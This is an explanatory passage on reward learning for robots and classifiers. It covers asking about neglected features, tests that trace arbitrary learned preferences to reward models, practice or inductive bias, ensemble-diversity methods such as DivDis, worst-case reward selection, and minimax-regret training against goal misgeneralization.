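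The researchers first tested this in simulation with a seven-joint arm that carried coffee past a laptop and a person. An artificial demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on request. Whichever one of the four features was neglected, the system recovered the true reward better than methods that asked about random features. When two were neglected, it usually still did better, though by varying amounts. Neglect sometimes did little harm. For example, demonstrations that ignored the cup's height above the table often kept it low anyway, so the robot did well on that feature before it asked any questions.

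### What people did when the robot asked

Twelve people then taught a physical arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They worsened it by an average of 0.018 without guidance and 0.016 after the robot showed its own attempt.

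This small gain came largely from how the system weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, even those from people who had been told which feature the robot had neglected reduced the reward by 0.017. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation may still be useful because, without it, the system has no good reason to assume which feature the new demonstrations are about. People who only watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the neglected feature.

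The request was also ambiguous because it named the feature the robot was unsure about but not the kind of demonstration that would help. When the robot was unsure about the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the cup closer to the laptop than before. Others kept the cup as far away as possible.

### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same detection method but ask people to compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating again. The system starts by editing the estimate of the person's preferences that it got from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. To identify irrelevant features, it asks a language model about each feature ten times. The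 more often the answer is "irrelevant", the closer to zero it holds that feature's weight.

Discarding the old estimate matters because a confident mistake takes many answers to correct. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.1 for distance from the laptop, with a standard error of 0.1, but the true weight is 0.6. If a few comparisons then suggest 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, averaging the two estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, gives only 0.2, while discarding the first gives 0.6.

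The system then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. The pairs tend to differ in the neglected features, since it is most uncertain about those. The system can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

The researchers tested 20 combinations of scene and neglected features in simulation. On average, the edited estimate led to a 13.0% higher reward than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions, when the neglected features were how close a utensil came to a person and whether it pointed at them.

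If the system wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it throws away good information, and the robot does worse until enough answers replace it. Explanations that tell people to focus on one feature can also make the robot do worse after a while, because people's answers then show how they want the robot to treat that feature but not how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward first rose with such explanations and then declined.

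A second group of 12 people compared simulated trajectories, answering ten questions per task. Both the edited estimate and the explanation improved the learned reward, and the two together helped most. The average improvement over standard questions, divided by its standard deviation across participants, was 1.4 with the edited estimate alone, 1.6 with the explanation alone and 5.8 with both. The explanation also reduced participants' reported workload, which fell from 24.7 to 17.6 out of 100 with standard questions.

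The researchers also had a physical robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations did not account for the distance to the cat, the arm still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard method than with the edited estimate.

### When the person really does not care

The variance test detects whether people consistently attended to a feature, but it doesn't show why they did not. In the example with the 10 cm standard deviation, the evidence for inattention would be equally strong if the laptop were broken and its owner didn't mind coffee on it. The system would avoid asking this owner an unnecessary question only if the language model judged the feature unimportant, and that judgment is about what a typical person would want. The model would probably rate distance from a laptop as important, so the system would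 mistake this owner's indifference for neglect.

What the robot learns next depends on how the owner understands the request. If the new demonstrations still vary freely, the robot can conclude that the laptop doesn't matter, because it now assumes that the owner is paying attention. But an owner who hears that the robot needs help with the laptop may politely keep the cup away from it, and the robot would then learn a preference that the request created.

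The opposite mistake is possible too. The researchers told the language model to mark a feature as unnecessary if its importance was unclear, so a person with an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from a particular fork, might neglect it in the demonstrations and never be asked about it. The system could also mistake low variance for careful attention. For example, if the laptop always stood in a far corner during teaching, the cup's distance from it might hardly vary.

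Neither user study tested real indifference, because the researchers told all participants that the robot should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and people. In both studies, the robot also asked about the feature that the researchers knew was neglected, so participants never dealt with a robot that had misidentified the neglected feature.

Comparisons probably handle indifference better than further demonstrations do. An indifferent person should choose the trajectory farther from the laptop about half the time, which correctly points to a weight near zero. With only ten answers, however, at least eight will fall on the same side by luck 11% of the time. The study's screen also had no button for "no preference". To improve the demonstration method, Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether the feature matters before asking anyone to demonstrate it.

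## How can the deciding influence be identified and changed?

Suppose a cup-carrying robot that learns from a reward model passes a laptop on the left on 95% of its trips, although the overseer rates both sides equally. A developer can look for the cause by removing one possible influence at a time, retraining the robot and checking whether the preference disappears.

### Substitution tests

The developer first replaces the reward model with a scorer that gives tied behaviours exactly the same reward but still distinguishes them from failures. For the cup robot, this could be a sensor on the table. If the retrained robots no longer favour the left, the reward model's extrapolation caused the preference. The difference in reward between success and failure should stay about the same, because larger rewards have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty, which could by itself change how often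 the robots choose each side.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar substitution for robot policies. The original reward multiplied a reward model's score by a verifier's estimate of whether the robot succeeded. The researchers dropped the reward model and kept the verifier. In a drawer task, two training runs with the verifier alone succeeded in 55 and 53 of 64 attempts, and two with the full reward succeeded in 56 and 52. The reward model therefore made little difference to success. The test did not measure which of several successful behaviours the robots chose. The verifier had also learned from labels, so it may not have given exactly equal scores to behaviours rated as equally good.

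A sensor can't score an essay, but people could pick out the replies they consider equally good, and the developer could give each of those replies the group's average score. Trying a second reward model takes less work but is less conclusive, because several reward models can give higher scores to the same feature, as they did with lists.

In the next test, the developer can train the robot beforehand until it goes left and right equally often. Each robot may still settle on one side by chance, so the developer has to retrain several robots and see whether the side varies. If about half now settle on the right, the earlier preference for the left came from how often the robot had tried each route.

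This extra training also changes the network, which could affect the result in other ways. The developer could instead leave the network alone and make the robot take each route equally often during practice. Some algorithms correct for forced choices by giving less weight to attempts that the policy would rarely have made. The developer has to switch this correction off because it would restore the imbalance. If the update subtracts the average reward, the scores for left and right then rise equally fast, and the robot should keep its original 2:1 ratio. A final ratio of 2:1 would therefore show that unequal practice had caused the sharpening.

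Equalising practice is no help with an untested tie, because the competing rules produce the same behaviour throughout training.

If the preference remains after both tests, the remaining candidate is inductive bias. The developer can narrow this down by changing the starting model, the architecture or the optimizer, the method that turns errors into weight updates. Christian and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma and Llama on identical data and got different highest-scoring words, which pointed to the starting model. Scimeca and colleagues found that image classifiers relied on colour with all three architectures they tested, so no single architecture could be responsible.

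### Crossing reward models with seeds

A developer who suspects the reward model can also train a policy with every combination of several reward models and several random seeds. In this invented example, the figures show how often the robot goes left:

| | Policy seed 1 | Policy seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 90% | 88% |
| Reward model B | 12% | 15% |

The four results average 51.25%. The averages for the two reward models are 89% and 13.5%, while those for the two seeds are 51% and 51.5%. The squared differences from the overall average add up to 5,706.75. The reward models account for 5,700.25 of this, or 99.9%, and the seeds for only 0.25. The remaining 6.25 reflects particular combinations of reward model and seed, or noise.

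The pattern is striking, but four runs are too few to establish it. If the reward model had no influence and each run settled on left or right by a coin toss, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that both runs with each reward model agreed and the two reward models differed. With five reward models and five seeds for each, the chance that all the runs with each reward model agreed would be about one in a million.

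Two reward models are also weak evidence about reward models in general. If four out of five favoured the left, 32% of random pairs would still include one that did and one that didn't.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They trained agents on every combination of five reward functions written by a language model and five seeds, then measured the agents' performance. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, the choice of reward function explained 96% of the variance in performance. For a simulated hopping robot, it explained only 7%. Even with 25 runs per task, the 95% intervals were wide, at 66–100% for the grid world and 0–63% for the hopping robot.

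Smaller experiments can be badly misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with only one run could have reported an effect in either direction. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one robot policy reached a ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while another that differed only in its seed reached it in 2 of 20.

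### Why the shares need not add up

Testing one influence at a time can also give the wrong answer when influences overlap. In another invented example, both the reward model and the robot's early habits favour the left:

| | Learned reward | Scorer that keeps the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 95% left | 92% left |
| Equal practice | 93% left | 50% left |

Replacing the reward model lowers the figure by three points, and equalising practice lowers it by two. A developer who ran only these two tests would probably blame inductive bias. But making both changes together removes the preference, because either influence alone was enough to sustain it. If the preference had needed both influences, each change alone would have removed it, and each influence would have seemed to explain all of it. The developer should therefore test the two changes together as well as separately.

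The starting model's influence is especially hard to isolate because the model determines which behaviours the learner tries first and also affects how the learner generalises from them. If the developer replaces the starting model and the preference disappears, either effect could be responsible. Repeating the test with equal practice for both starting models would help separate the two effects.

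Chance influences overlap too. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained image generators repeatedly and scored how closely their pictures resembled real ones. They varied the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise that this kind of training adds at each step:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the score | Variance relative to varying everything |
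|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 0.336 | 59% |
| Starting weights | 0.294 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 25% |
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |

The separate figures add up to 129%, so fixing one source would reduce the variation by less than its figure suggests. When the researchers fixed all three sources, small rounding differences between runs still changed the weights by about 5–6%, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047.

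In other experiments, starting weights and data order both mattered. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) tested every combination of a set of starting weights and a set of data orders, and found that the two had effects of similar size. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found the same for behaviour on unfamiliar data, although neither affected accuracy on familiar data.

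Sometimes only the combination of starting weights and data order matters, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two was responsible. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten of their networks that had learned about cities. How well a network had originally generalised did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights.

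### A remedy for each kind of tie

A developer who knows which influence decided the outcome can usually change that outcome. Averaging several reward models can shrink an arbitrary gap in scores, and having the learner practise the behaviours more evenly can stop an early habit from growing. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the kind of tie.

The developer can find out why the two trips were rated equally by showing the overseer a full account of both. If the ratings now differ, the overseer had missed a difference that affects the rating. If they stay equal, the overseer is indifferent between these two trips, but the rules that produced them may still lead to different behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

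An indifferent tie requires little action from the developer. If people who work near the robot want to know where it will go, the developer can choose a default, such as "pass on the left", and state it openly. If variety is useful, as in creative writing, the developer can use a method that spreads probability over all the correct answers. More feedback on the same choice would not help, because the overseer has no preference between the options.

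When two behaviours tie because the overseer can't see how they differ, the overseer needs better observation, such as a second camera that shows the laptop. Without it, a new seed or a different starting model might by chance produce a robot that keeps the laptop dry, but the overseer couldn't tell that this was an improvement. The substitution tests can't reveal the damage either. Replacing the overseer's score with one from a sensor on the table can show why the robot goes left, but the sensor gives wet and dry trips the same score.

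When training has not tested which of several candidate rules a learner follows, it needs cases in which those rules lead to different behaviour. Putting a single laptop on the training table may be enough, but someone has to think of doing so. Robots that ask about neglected features can help if the relevant feature is on their list. Developers can also train several different solutions and look for cases where they behave differently.

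### Training several solutions and choosing one

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed such a method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their introductory example, a classifier learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can label them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background.

DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly. The method also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier, which might include cows in deserts. It trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on these pictures, so that one head's answer provides no information about another's.

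Training the heads to give independent answers would work better than training them to disagree, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to a background classifier would also rely on the background. If the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree on half of them, and their answers are independent.

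A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets more of them right. One picture of a cow in a desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

In one test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better member of a separately trained ensemble raised its accuracy to only 36.0%, because choosing helps little if all the candidates have learned the same shortcut.

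DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy at recognising tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. It did less well on celebrity faces, with 55.0% accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. An earlier method reached 81.1% on the same measure, but its developers had tuned it using labels that identified the groups.

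Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models to have different input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a slight change in each pixel would change a model's output. For each pair of models, the training adds a penalty of cos²(g₁, g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the two models' gradients for the same image. The penalty is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles.

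With this penalty alone, each model tended to rely on a few isolated pixels. The researchers therefore added a second penalty that steers the gradients towards the ways natural images vary.

The researchers tested the method on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Models trained in the ordinary way relied only on the easiest picture, a handwritten digit. When the researchers made each picture in turn the only reliable one, these models averaged 62.5% accuracy across the four tests and scored close to chance on three of them. The full method, which also fine-tunes and combines models, averaged 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for models trained directly on the test conditions.

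On the tumour images, the method raised accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. This result is not directly comparable with DivDis's, because Teney and colleagues retrained only a classifier on top of a frozen network.

The figures also assume that someone always picks the best model for each test. A developer could not identify that model from accuracy on familiar hospitals, and different models tended to do best at different new hospitals. So although the set contained good models, a developer would need more information to find them. For the tumour images, a developer could have ranked the models almost perfectly with labels for 1% of the test set, which is fewer than 1,000 images.

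More seriously, the set may not include the intended solution. Teney and colleagues point out that methods learning only two models, such as DivDis with its usual two heads, could not cover all four pictures in a collage. For the cup robot, the candidates might be "take the shortest way" and "stay near the edge of the table". A test with a laptop might favour the second, although that rule avoids the laptop only by accident. The developer should therefore check how well the chosen solution does on new test cases, as well as whether it beats the alternatives. If even the best candidate often fails, the intended rule is probably missing.

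### Choosing a reward or a behaviour cautiously

When no further feedback is available, a developer can look for a choice that would be acceptable under every reward function that fits the existing feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) formalise this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They criticise the usual practice of picking one compatible reward function arbitrarily and treating it as the true one. If F is the set of compatible reward functions and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when r is the true one, their rule is to choose the x that minimises

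max L(r, x) over all r in F.

The loss that remains in the worst case measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If this loss is too high, the developer needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice assigns different values to the objects along a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit six pieces of feedback allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrarily chosen reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

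Caution halves the largest possible error here, but the range still includes zero. The feedback therefore doesn't even guarantee that Alice prefers steering right.

Caution can also lead to worse results when the choice is between behaviours. Suppose the cup robot doesn't know whether its owner cares about the laptop. A detour loses 1 point, and a wet laptop loses 10, but only if the owner cares. If the direct route is certain to wet the laptop, the cautious rule chooses the detour, which falls at most 1 point short of the best choice. But if 99% of such owners don't care, the direct route falls short by an average of only 0.09 points, and the detour by 0.99. The rule ignores these probabilities, so a robot that applied it to every conceivable concern could make many needless detours.

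### Training where the agent does worst

The same idea can guide the choice of training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines an agent's regret in a game level as the best possible average reward in that level minus the agent's own average reward. In minimax-regret training, an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

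If the coin is away from the end in only 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses little reward on average, so ordinary training may leave that behaviour unchanged. But the agent's regret in those levels can be as large as the coin's value, and an adversary that finds them can present them repeatedly.

The paper proves that if training stops within ε of the highest possible average reward, and at most a share ε of levels can reveal the wrong goal, the agent may still pursue that goal. It also proves that if training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent comes within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. This second result assumes that the agent can observe everything about a level. Otherwise, a single policy may have to give up some reward in common levels to avoid large losses in rare ones.

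The researchers tested this in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. With all the regret-based methods, 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was also enough with ordinary training, so the share of revealing levels needed depends on the task.

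The adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, which can be difficult. In the game with keys and chests, one method used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a level as its estimate, and it did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate could be far too low and hide the agent's regret. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the most flexible adversary prevented the problem in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal the wrong goal.

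If none of the original levels can reveal the wrong goal, the adversary has to create levels that can. One version succeeded by editing existing levels, because it could move the cheese away from the corner. The reward must also be correct in the new levels. If an adversary put a laptop on the cup robot's table but the overseer still couldn't see it, a wet laptop would add nothing to the measured regret, so training would not push the robot to change its route.
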